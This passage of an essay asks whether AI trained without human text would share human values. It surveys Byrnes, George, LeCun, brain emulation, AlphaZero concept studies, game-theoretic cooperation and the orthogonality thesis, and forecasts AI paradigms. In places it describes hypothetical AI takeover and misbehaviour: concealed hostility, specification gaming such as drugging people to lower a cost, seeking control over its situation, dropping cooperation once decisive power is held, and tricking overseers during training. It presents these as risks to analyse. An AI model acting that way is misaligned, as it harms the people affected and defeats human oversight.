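Much of the plan is still missing. Nobody has a detailed model of human emotions or knows how strong sympathy should be relative to pride. The programmers also face a dilemma about when to stop training the drives. If they keep updating them, the AI will eventually find situations where the training signal rewards the wrong thing. If they stop, the AI will keep learning, and its old reactions may no longer apply to the things they were meant for. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* adds that Byrnes's account of human social instincts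 needs much more experimental data.

If the plan succeeded, an AI could inherit human-like social drives from a simplified copy of what human genes provide, without imitating human text. It might even be nicer than most people because it lacked spite. But it would have these drives only if its designers chose to include them and succeeded in doing so.

### Dileep George and fixing problems as they appear

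Dileep George, who co-founded the AI companies Numenta and Vicarious, agrees with Byrnes about much of the technology. Both think that the cortex may use roughly the same learning algorithm for vision, movement, language and reasoning, and that this algorithm could be the key to powerful AI. George wants to discover it. In a podcast interview, he suggested that AI will develop gradually and that people will notice problems and adapt. He also spoke of keeping strong AI as a tool rather than a successor.

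Byrnes thinks researchers should work out how to give such an AI good motives before they discover the algorithm. He doubts that studying the cortex will reveal how to do this, because the innate drives are elsewhere in the brain. He also doubts that obvious problems always get solved. People disagree about what is obvious, and companies that profit from AI will have reasons to play down its risks. An AI that did not care about people could still make its owner a lot of money, just as enslaved people who secretly hated their owners did profitable work while waiting for a chance to rebel.

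He also doesn't think strong AI would stay a tool for long. He asks people who disagree whether almost all companies will eventually have AI founders and managers. If an AI could start and run a business as well as the best entrepreneurs, and anyone could copy it cheaply, human managers would struggle to compete.

The disagreement depends largely on speed. Developers have repaired many faults in language models after release, which supports George. Byrnes imagines that one group has built brain-like AGI, that training it takes far less computing power than most people expect, and that many other groups can do the same within a year or two at most. People would have little time to learn from their mistakes. If progress from a weak brain-like system to a powerful one took decades, George's approach would be much more reasonable.

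Byrnes and George now both work at Astera, Byrnes as a research fellow and George as head of AI research. Byrnes writes that a few Astera staff work on safety, but that the people trying to build brain-like AGI there don't all share his view of the danger.

### LeCun's world-model agents

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has proposed another design inspired by animals and children. His 2022 plan for autonomous machine intelligence has three main parts. A world model predicts how the world will change after each possible action. A cost module scores each prediction, giving better outcomes lower scores. A planner searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total score.

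If s is the state of the world and a is an action, the world model f predicts the next state as s′ = f(s, a). The planner looks for the actions that minimise C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where T is how many steps ahead it looks. The cost C has a hard-wired part, which the designers write and training cannot change, and a learned part, which estimates how much hard-wired cost will follow. The agent carries out the start of the best plan, observes what happens and plans again.

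The world model would learn mainly from video and other sensor data. AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded to develop such systems, says its models predict abstract features of a scene and ignore unpredictable details. A model of a busy street might predict that a cyclist will turn left without predicting how each leaf will move.

People appear in much of this video, so the world model could learn a lot about human behaviour, but it would only supply forecasts. A robot might be carrying coffee across a room where a child is playing, with a planner that minimises only spilled coffee and wasted time. Even if the world model predicts perfectly that the shortest route will knock the child over, the planner will choose that route unless the fall would spill the coffee or cause a delay. More video would improve the forecast, but the planner would still give no weight to the child's safety.

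Values therefore enter through the cost module. LeCun suggested that designers could encourage social behaviour by making an agent feel good when it interacts with people, and empathy by making it feel good when it perceives joy in the people nearby. AMI Labs also says its agents will plan "subject to safety guardrails", which would rule out some plans however well they scored. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said the aim was to build systems that are controllable and safe by design, unlike language models, which developers try to make safe by fine-tuning.

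This has an advantage, because designers could add a rule against hitting people and the planner would apply it to every plan without retraining. But they would still have to define "hitting a person" in terms of the abstract features the world model had learned, and the rule would work only as well as that definition. The robot could also hurt the child in ways the rule did not cover.

Byrnes agrees with LeCun that such agents need good built-in motives, but he doesn't think LeCun's plan would provide them. Hard-wiring the cost prevents training from changing it, but this doesn't help if the cost is wrong. A cost that falls whenever the agent perceives joy is close to Sympathy Reward alone, and a powerful planner might lower it by drugging people. RL agents already show this kind of specification gaming, and a better world model would help the planner find more ways to do it.

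LeCun has also argued that AI will want things like self-preservation only if someone builds those wants in. Byrnes replies that such wants can follow from harmless-looking drives. For example, a curious AI might realise that people could fail to give it enough interesting things to do, and seek control over its situation to prevent that.

AMI Labs is still far from building an agent that could test these arguments. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) says that LeCun told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving after 12 years, and that he raised a reported $1 billion in seed funding. By March 2026 the company was valued at $3.5 billion. *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, an encyclopedia article, says the company does not expect to have a product to sell for around five years. Its first partner is Nabla, whose software writes up doctors' conversations with patients.

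ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company's head of world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve…*, describes an October study in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero found that a small model could represent the world better than a language model 660 times its size. This result concerns the world model and has no bearing on what the cost module should contain.

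### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would copy a person's brain in enough detail for a computer simulation of it to think and behave like that person. The copy would include the hypothalamus and brainstem as well as the cortex, so it would have the person's innate drives and everything those drives had led the person to learn and love.

An accurate brain emulation would inherit more from humans than a language model does. A language model learns from what people write, which leaves out much of what they feel and includes a great deal of fiction. The emulation would have human wants without having to learn them from text, and it would reflect on them as the original person would. If it revised its values, it would start from human ones and respond to the arguments with human feelings.

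Those values would still belong to one person. A copy of someone cruel would be cruel, and even a copy of someone kind might not stay kind after thousands of years of unchecked power. If an emulation took over, the result might resemble human autocracy more than most AI takeovers would, because the ruler's wants would come from a human life. Byrnes thinks emulations would raise some of the same worries as his own proposal, because they too would have to handle extreme power and technologies that no human brain has dealt with.

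The technology is also a long way off. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, with trillions of connections. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would be unlikely to invent the necessary scanner quickly, even if it were superintelligent. Such a scanner might perhaps use injectable robots to record every connection from inside the brain. Running a scanned brain without slowly changing its personality would be another hard problem. He would much prefer to have brain scanning before brain-like AGI, so he supports research on mapping brains.

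### Whether a machine could learn values by growing up among people

Someone could object that people aren't born with most of their values. Children raised in different places learn to revere different things, such as ancestors or free speech, though their hypothalamuses are much the same. If culture supplies values, then a brain-like AGI raised among people should acquire them too, whatever reward function its programmers give it.

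The objection is right about the content of many values. Culture can even change whose feelings people care about. In one of Byrnes's examples, someone who thinks of bees as little machines starts to care about them after reading a blog post, or because their friends do. But culture can produce both this concern for bees and Bob's love of wine because the person already cares about other people, wants their approval or can feel sympathy. The innate drives may be few and simple and still be necessary for what people learn through them.

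Byrnes therefore thinks raising a machine among people would work only if it had the right innate drives. Without them, a brain-like AGI would treat its upbringing the way the observer treats Ahmed's queue. It would learn which behaviour earned it praise, freedom and money, and behave well as long as that was useful. The people raising it might mistake this for good character. The psychopaths in Byrnes's example also had human upbringings, which suggests that culture alone is not enough, even in a human body.

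This evidence is limited because psychopathy is a matter of degree and upbringing affects how people with such traits behave. Byrnes accepts that culture matters but attributes much of the variation in adult motivation to genes. He plans to study how differences in innate drives lead to differences in personality, partly to find out why some people become sincere truth-seekers and others tell people what they want to hear.

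Even with human-like drives, a machine would grow up in very different conditions from a child. Human instincts developed in creatures with human bodies that learn at human speed and depend on others for years. A machine might think much faster than its teachers and not need them for long. It might also lack the drives that make teenagers rebel, which could make it easier to raise. If its social drives worked under these conditions, it could absorb human values from the people around it without pretraining on human text, but it would also absorb their prejudices.

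## Reasons to expect shared values without human data

An AI that never learned from human text, and whose designers never copied human social drives, would still operate in the same world as people. It might find the same concepts useful, learn to get along with other agents, receive rewards for things its developers like, or reason its way to the same moral conclusions. Any of these could give it some values in common with humans.

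### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

In the Forethought essay on human takeover, Tom Davidson claims that people and AI systems pick up the same natural concepts, and he thinks evidence from machine learning supports this. The claim is plausible because a mind that sorted the world into useless categories would predict it badly. But most of the evidence comes from networks that learned from human data. An image classifier, for example, may recognise mountain tops only because people took the photographs and wrote the labels.

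McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, avoided this problem by studying a program that learned chess only by playing itself. They defined a concept as any rule that turns a chess position into a number. For example, "bishop pair" is 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise, and "mobility" is a score for how freely the pieces can move. They took some concepts from the chess program Stockfish and added 116 of their own, such as forks and pins.

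AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers, and each represents a position as 16,384 numbers. For each concept and layer, the team fitted a simple formula called a probe. If z is the layer's list of numbers, the probe estimates the concept as w·z + b, where w is a list of weights, most of them zero, and b is a constant. They scored each probe on new positions using

r² = 1 − (the probe's squared error ÷ the squared error from always guessing the average).

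A perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the team measured how far the probe beat random guessing. Because the probe is so simple, a high score suggests that the network has already done most of the computation the concept requires.

The probes recovered many human concepts, often more accurately from inside the network than from the raw board. The concepts developed in a very similar way in a second training run. Early in training, AlphaZero's forecast of the result mostly followed material (the total worth of each side's pieces), and king safety and mobility became important only later. But the probes' estimates were incomplete, and AlphaZero's choice of openings did not develop in the same order as human opening play. McGrath and colleagues also caution that a probe finds only a correlation, so the network might represent a concept without using it.

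In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They searched its internal representations for candidates, then kept those that were missing from human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters studied positions illustrating these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, and their scores on new positions rose by 6 to 42 percentage points.

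This partly supports Davidson, because people could learn even concepts that no human player had taught the machine. But four players is a small sample, and the researchers had discarded the concepts that were hardest to teach. The published version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares the search for concepts to finding a needle in a haystack. AlphaZero may have many other concepts that nobody has found or could learn.

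Results from a different chess program are less encouraging. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which drive its strongest play. The concepts may still have influenced the move, since the last layers can keep a conclusion based on them without keeping the concepts themselves. But finding a human concept in a network doesn't show that the concept controls its behaviour.

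### Whether different models converge

Outside chess, researchers disagree about how similar models' representations become. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that capable models are converging on one shared picture of reality. They compared language models with vision models by checking whether both represented the same items as similar. For instance, if a vision model places a photo of a harbour near photos of boats and beaches, a language model might place the harbour photo's caption near the captions of those other photos. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. The researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference between the models.

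Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued in 2026 that some of the apparent convergence arose because larger networks can score higher on these measures by chance. After they corrected for this, most of the similarity in overall structure disappeared, but there was still some overlap in which items the models represented as close neighbours. This is a weaker form of convergence than the original hypothesis proposed.

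Even that form may depend partly on people, who chose what to photograph and wrote the captions. AlphaZero is better evidence because it learned without human data. But chess makes agreement unusually likely, because human players and AlphaZero have the same board, legal moves and aim.

In the open world, an agent's concepts also depend on what it can perceive and do. Minai argues that AI agents with very different bodies and senses from ours may lack the common framework with people that they would need to agree on values. People can understand why a bee stings someone who swats at it, because people also defend themselves when attacked. But an AI might have no relatives, not age as animals do, and be able to copy its own mind. It would need the concept of gravity as much as people do, but it might have little use for concepts such as growing old or losing a parent, except to predict what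 people do.

### Sharing a concept without wanting what it names

Davidson's argument also has to show that shared concepts lead to shared goals. A reader of the Forethought essay objected that misgeneralised goals need not make sense to people. Another reader replied that an unintended goal can still be easy to express in human terms. In one example from the discussion, a system meant to identify tumours had learned to identify rulers, a goal that people can understand but that doesn't help patients.

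The objector accepted the distinction but still expected goals to become harder to understand as systems grow more complex, though they admitted they had no strong evidence for this. As evidence, the second reader noted that when researchers replace part of a network with a component that follows their plain-language explanation of it, the network often stops working properly, which suggests that the explanation missed something.

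Even perfect agreement on concepts would not guarantee shared values. A version of AlphaZero rewarded for losing would still need the concept of king safety to put its own king in danger. It could share most of the original's concepts while pursuing the opposite goal.

Natural concepts therefore make it more likely that people could understand an AI's goals, at least where the goals concern things that both people and the AI can observe. They give almost no reason to expect that people would like those goals. Davidson expects AI to have broadly good goals partly because developers will try hard to instil them, but this reason depends on the developers succeeding.

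### Cooperation learned among other agents

Many animals cooperate without having learned it from human writing. Natural selection favoured helping relatives and others who were likely to return the help. If developers trained AI agents among other agents, as Ineffable Intelligence plans to do in its simulations, training might favour cooperation in a similar way.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied cooperation around 1980 by running computer tournaments of a game called the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or betray. A common version gives both players 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Betrayal always scores more points within a single round, but the best-known winner, a program called Tit for Tat, cooperated first and then copied the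 other player's previous move.

Cooperation can be the better strategy when players expect to meet again. Suppose each player gets 3 points for a round in which both cooperate and 1 point for a round in which both betray, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5. Let w be the chance that each round is followed by another, and suppose the other player cooperates until betrayed and then always betrays. An agent that always cooperates can expect 3 ÷ (1 − w) points in total, and one that always betrays can expect 5 + w ÷ (1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good when w is 0.5 or more, so an RL agent that met the same partners often enough could learn to cooperate without anyone rewarding kindness.

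If one player becomes so powerful that the other cannot retaliate, the stronger player can collect 5 points every round, for a total of 5 ÷ (1 − w), which is more than 3 ÷ (1 − w) however likely another round is. An AI that had seized decisive power would be in this position with respect to people. If it had cooperated only because cooperating benefited it, it would have no reason to continue.

But people often keep cooperating when they don't benefit from it. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets any. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, yet many proposers offer half. One reader of the Forethought essay gave this as a reason to doubt that evolution simply made people selfish, and another replied that equal splits partly reflect the culture of rich countries. Either way, a habit that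 developed because it was useful can persist after it stops being useful. This would be a fortunate kind of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent rewarded for what it gains by cooperating comes to value cooperation itself.

How much we can rely on this depends on whether the agent can tell when betrayal is safe. Human emotions are fairly crude, and people in small groups could seldom be sure that nobody would find out. A very capable AI might judge this much better, which is why Steven Byrnes expects agents without innate social drives to stop cooperating as soon as it no longer benefits them. AI agents might also learn to cooperate only with each other. Evolution made people loyal to their own groups and often vicious to outsiders, and agents trained in a simulated world might treat all of humanity as outsiders.

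While many agents hold some power, each may do better by obeying laws and trading than by fighting. This makes a takeover less likely, but we can infer little from it about what an AI would do after one. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that an AI in control might leave people a billionth or a trillionth of all resources out of slight kindness. Space has so many resources that even this share could support an enormous human population. But the AI would use nearly everything else for whatever it wanted.

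### What developers choose to reward

Developers will want AI that people like to use, however it is built. Davidson thinks this gives AI an advantage over humans, because evolution often rewarded selfishness when people could get away with it. Developers at least try to reward good behaviour, can watch an AI far more closely than anyone can watch a child, and can sometimes monitor its thinking. Companies also have a commercial reason to do this. Someone in the discussion of his essay pointed out that one bad act by an AI reflects on millions of copies and on the company that made it.

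Some of these advantages depend on human data. Developers can read much of a language model's reasoning because the model writes it in human language. An agent that learned entirely from its own experience might plan in a form that nobody can read, so developers would have to judge it mostly by its actions. Another reader thought Davidson's conclusion might hold if developers used only pretraining and a little human feedback, but expected alignment to be much harder with more RL on outcomes. A third replied that data still matter most with RL, so developers who control the data can control the values.

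Developers would also have to recognise bad behaviour in systems cleverer than themselves. Davidson suggests that people might bootstrap, aligning a slightly superhuman AI that then helps them align a more capable one. Greenblatt doubts a similar proposal, because it seems to imply that GPT-2 could supervise the far more capable GPT-4 through a chain of models in between. He says that in tests, such chains helped with chess puzzles but not with training ChatGPT's reward model. He thinks a chain might work if every model in it reasoned carefully about what better-informed people would want, but each model would then already have to be well aligned.

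A further problem is that an AI takeover would be evidence that the developers had failed to give the AI good values. Suppose they give good values to 80 out of 100 powerful AI systems, and that 5% of those 80 would take over, compared with 50% of the other 20. We would then expect 4 takeovers by systems with good values and 10 by the rest. Only about 29% of the systems that took over would have good values, even though 80% of all the systems do.

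Barnett (2023), in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, did not think that an AI takeover would be strong evidence of failure, partly because the word "takeover" is vague. He asked, for example, whether Europe "took over the world" in the age of imperialism. But if a takeover means that the AI acts against its builders' wishes, something they tried to do must have gone wrong. They might have failed to make the AI obedient and still succeeded in giving it decent aims.

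Developers' efforts are probably the best reason to expect an AI to behave well in any paradigm. But they are much less reassuring about an AI that has taken over, and least reassuring if the developers could never read its thoughts.

### Moral truth and the orthogonality thesis

A sufficiently intelligent AI might work out for itself what is right. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that being in agony gives anyone a reason to want it to stop, whatever else they want. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that natural selection easily explains why people love their children and favour their friends, since both helped their ancestors' genes to spread, but it explains much less well why some people conclude that a stranger's suffering matters as much as their own. If people reached that conclusion by reasoning, other intelligent beings might reach it too, much as they would discover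 prime numbers.

This would produce shared values only if moral truths exist, a capable mind can find them, and finding them changes what it wants. People would also have to accept the same truths on reflection. Otherwise the AI could be right about morality and still create a future that most people would hate.

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012, states that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This challenges the idea that an AI that knows what is right will want to do it. An AI might know that torture is wrong the way an atheist historian knows what counts as a sin, with no wish to act on that knowledge. So the thesis could be true even if moral truths exist.

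Planning algorithms give the thesis some support. Yann LeCun's proposed planner would search in the same way whether its cost function measured human suffering or a shortage of paperclips. The search would not make it switch from one cost function to the other unless switching lowered the cost measured by its current function.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. Training might produce some combinations of intelligence and goals far more often than others. Someone might also build an AI that wanted to do whatever was right, and that AI would change its plans if it discovered a moral truth. But it would need to want that first, and training it to maximize a game score or a company's profits would probably not give it that desire.

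A weaker hope is that people and AI systems would agree after long reflection, whether or not any moral truth exists. Greenblatt expects thoughtful people to converge largely on views somewhat like utilitarianism, but he expects much less convergence between himself and AI systems. He thinks current training could give AI systems complicated and rather warped values that leave out things people care about, and he knows of no similar argument about other people. Barnett is more hopeful. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he expects AIs to think much as people do in many of the ways that matter, even if their networks are very different from brains. He also considers it arbitrary to rank human values above AI values from an impartial standpoint, so he is less worried about whether they converge.

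Human values aren't fixed either. Davidson imagines someone a thousand years ago who said that only God was good but also loved friends, stories and food. Scientific and intellectual progress later undermined the stated view. Davidson accepts that new discoveries could change an AI's values just as much, but he argues that people who stayed in control would change their minds too. This is a fair point about the uncertainty of the human future, though it doesn't show that humans and AIs would end up with the same values.

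Moral convergence would be very reassuring, since it could correct even a badly trained AI. But nobody knows how to test for it before giving an AI a lot of power, and people still disagree about ethics after thousands of years of argument. The possibility of convergence is little more than a reason not to be certain that an AI without human data would want worthless things.

### Extraterrestrials as a test case

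Intelligent aliens would have learned nothing from human writing, but they would live under the same laws of physics and would probably have evolved among rivals, relatives and partners. If we would trust them with the future, we must think good values don't require human data.

Greenblatt and Barnett disagreed about this in the 2023 forum discussion. Greenblatt guessed that a universe run by aliens would have 50–90% of the value of one run by humans, well above his estimate for one run by AI systems that had taken over. He lowered his figure mainly because he was unsure what aliens would be like, including how many would be sadistic or lack empathy. He would also be fairly happy to hand control to dogs if someone first made them as intelligent as people while keeping what is essential about dogs. He had little confidence in many of these judgments.

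Barnett found it bizarre to rank aliens above AI systems, which learn from human data and whose makers will try to align them. He compared it to trusting aliens more than humanity's genetically engineered descendants. He also denied that deception was a special problem for AI, since evolution and culture can also reward aliens and people for misleading others. For example, someone asked what they would do as world dictator may well give a nicer answer than the truth.

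Greenblatt had two reasons for trusting aliens. He thought they would be in roughly the same position as humanity, so it was fair to be willing to swap places with them. He also gave less weight to any of his own values that depended on accidents of human evolution. The AI he imagined, by contrast, had spent the equivalent of 100 million years predicting low-quality web text before its developers selected it for results, including success at tricking its overseers. He admitted that this was somewhat worse than he expected the typical case to be.

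He explained his standard more fully in another discussion, where he compared three societies. The first consists of people much like us. The second consists of people like us in nearly every way, except that they have an inherited, permanent desire to maximise paperclips and care about other things only as a means to that. The third consists of very strange aliens who have something like our concepts of pain, altruism and morality, and care about them roughly as much as we do. Greenblatt would be almost equally happy with the ordinary people and the aliens, but quite unhappy with the paperclip maximisers, although they are human. He even thinks that handing the universe to the aliens in Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, who eat their own children, would be only mildly worse than human control, because he expects them to reflect and improve.

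His standard requires moral concern as well as moral concepts, but not human ancestry or human data. He can expect many aliens to meet it because they would probably have evolved in societies where they depended on each other. A system trained from scratch to win games or increase profits would have no such history. If its developers trained it in a simulated society instead, it might be more like an alien species, although a few months of simulation could select for very different traits than millions of years of evolution would.

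Barnett's reply also becomes weaker if the AI learned without human data. He gave two reasons to expect AI values to be closer to ours than alien values would be: AI is trained on human data, and developers try to align it. Without human data, only the second reason remains, and a takeover would suggest that the developers had at least partly failed. The values of such an AI could easily be further from ours than the aliens' values would be.

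## Which paradigm is likely to produce transformative AI

Premise 1 of the inheritance argument is a forecast that developers will train transformative AI largely on human data. The strongest public models of late 2026 are language models with a lot of RL added, so the premise would hold if one of them, or a close successor, transformed the world first. Some researchers doubt that language models can become transformative. Steven Byrnes doubts that they would still share human values if they did, because he thinks they would have to stop imitating humans in the process.

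### How far language models have come

The nonprofit METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reports that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, a company working on a rival paradigm has little time to catch up.

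AI also proved famous conjectures in 2026. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, which roughly means that nobody expects a fast method to exist. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction. In November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. No model could have copied either proof from human writing, because nobody had written one.

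Models do worse when success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

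*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmark scores with data from inside two AI companies. The forecast length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If Naam is right, language models are further from transforming the world than METR's results suggest, and there is more time for another paradigm to do it first. But a gap between benchmark scores and ordinary work is not evidence that another paradigm would close it sooner.

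### Pretraining is improving again

Premise 1 also depends on whether developers can still get more out of existing text and code. One measure is pretraining loss, which is lower the better a model predicts data it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for its base models. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the models typically gave the actual next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

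*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss in this series of 13 models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that most other AI methods harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. If he is right, developers have a strong reason to keep pretraining.

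Several people doubt that the change is as large or as lasting as it looks. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user offers the simpler explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The test data are a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

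Broader measures of ability show no matching jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, so it does not capture any gain from reasoning at length.

Even a one-off catch-up would support premise 1 to some extent, because it would mean that pretraining had room to improve. Small-scale experiments suggest that most of the improvement came from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained public model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 on public text collections from the same period, then tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times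 more efficient. The newer collections came from broader searches of the web and better filtering, so developers were still finding ways to make better use of text that people had already written.

A safety policy could change this. Pachocki proposes that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and wait at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays a concern from Anthropic that such limits would encourage companies to get more out of RL. The models would then depend less on human text.

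### Reasons to expect a different paradigm

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton argued that language models learn to predict what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent has to predict what will happen and find out when it was wrong. In his view, language models have no goal in the world, so nothing counts as the right thing to do, and they don't learn from their experience in ordinary use. He expects agents that learn from experience to overtake them. In a 2019 essay, he argued that methods built on human knowledge tend to lose to general methods that make better use of growing computing power.

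Part of this objection no longer holds, because models trained with RL on mathematics or code get feedback on whether their answers are right. But this training mostly happens before release, on tasks that people chose, and it is still very different from an agent's learning continually for years.

Yann LeCun has a mathematical objection to systems that write one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer irreversibly off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is then (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1% and the answer is 5,000 tokens long, that chance is less than 1%. But the formula assumes the model can never recover from a mistake, and current reasoning models often notice an error and go back. A long proof that passes a checker is good evidence that they can recover.

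His other objection is that text alone cannot teach a machine how the physical world works. He bases this on an estimate that a four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes through the eyes as a large language model reads in training. The mathematical results of 2026 do little to answer this objection, since proofs require no knowledge of how a cup falls. But a machine may not need that knowledge to transform research, finance or warfare. Investors are backing both critics' alternatives through companies such as Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs.

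Surveys of researchers look less reliable in light of later progress. In a survey of 475 respondents that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Time horizons were then about an hour, and no AI had settled a famous conjecture. The respondents may still be right, partly because much of the progress since then came from new kinds of RL, which some of them would not have counted as scaling up.

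In an older survey, conducted by AI Impacts in October 2023, 2,778 researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Those 24 years would leave plenty of time for a new paradigm, since the design behind today's language models dates only from 2017. The pace of progress since 2023 makes such a long wait look much less likely.

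Byrnes bases his own forecast on human history. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he points out that people have much the same brains as their ancestors in Pleistocene Africa, yet have since invented language, science and industry without anyone supplying the training data. He thinks language models cannot do this, and that somebody will eventually build a machine that can because the profits would be so large.

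He doesn't expect language models to stop improving, but he compares them to chess engines, which keep getting better at chess without becoming good at everything else. He accepts that language models have become more powerful than he would have guessed, but he thinks they still struggle more the further a task is from anything in their training data.

### Byrnes's either-or

Byrnes thinks human-like values will be lost whether or not his forecast is right. If language models continue to get their abilities mainly by imitating people, he argues, they will never get far beyond what people have written, and superintelligence will come from another paradigm. If somebody does find a way to take language models far beyond human data, Byrnes thinks it can only work by making them search for actions that achieve outcomes, and that such a search is ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent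 it.

In 2023, *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* similarly argued that the same limits restrict both what language models can do and how dangerous they are, so removing the limits on capability would also remove the limits on danger. It also predicted that language models would never make outstanding scientific discoveries on their own. One commenter objected that a system trained to predict text full of people's decisions might become an agent just by getting better at prediction.

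If the models that found the proofs of 2026 are still mainly imitative, the claim that imitators can't get far beyond human writing has to be narrowed. Byrnes could reply that mathematics is a special case, because a program such as Lean can check whether each step of a model's proof is valid. He has noted that people invented mathematics without proof assistants. On this view, settling a conjecture that people had already stated is much easier than building a new science over centuries with no outside check on which ideas are good.

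That defence is reasonable, but it means language models could still be the first to transform the world, or the first to take it over, even if they fall short of Byrnes's standard. His argument is about superintelligence, whereas transformative AI need only change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A system could do that while still needing people to pose its problems, or experiments to check its answers.

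Pretraining on human text could also, in principle, produce abilities that no human has. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Scientists who write up an experiment copy the results from their instruments, but a model that predicts those results has to work out what happened in the experiment. Yudkowsky meant this as a warning, and it weakens the idea that a good predictor must resemble a person. But it also means that surpassing people doesn't by itself show that a system has become an outcome-seeker.

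### How much of the ability came from reinforcement learning

If RL supplied most of the ability to find new proofs, then the 2026 models are already partway to being the outcome-seeking agents that Byrnes fears. One comparison suggests that RL contributed a lot. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and that much of the difference came from RL. Mowshowitz similarly argues that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress came from post-training and reasoning.

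Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds, in more general data, that progress sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. It adds that its measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where RL is easiest to apply, and that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

But RL on a weaker base model was apparently not enough for the great proofs. Pachocki says groundbreaking mathematics began with a model whose loss had fallen to about 0.76, after pretraining had started to improve again. Better prediction and more RL probably both contributed, but their effects are hard to separate because companies were improving both at once. Researchers could test this by giving the same base model, without any RL, many thousands of attempts at a conjecture and checking the results with Lean. If any proof was valid, RL had mainly made the model reliable;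 otherwise, RL had probably added something that human text did not supply.

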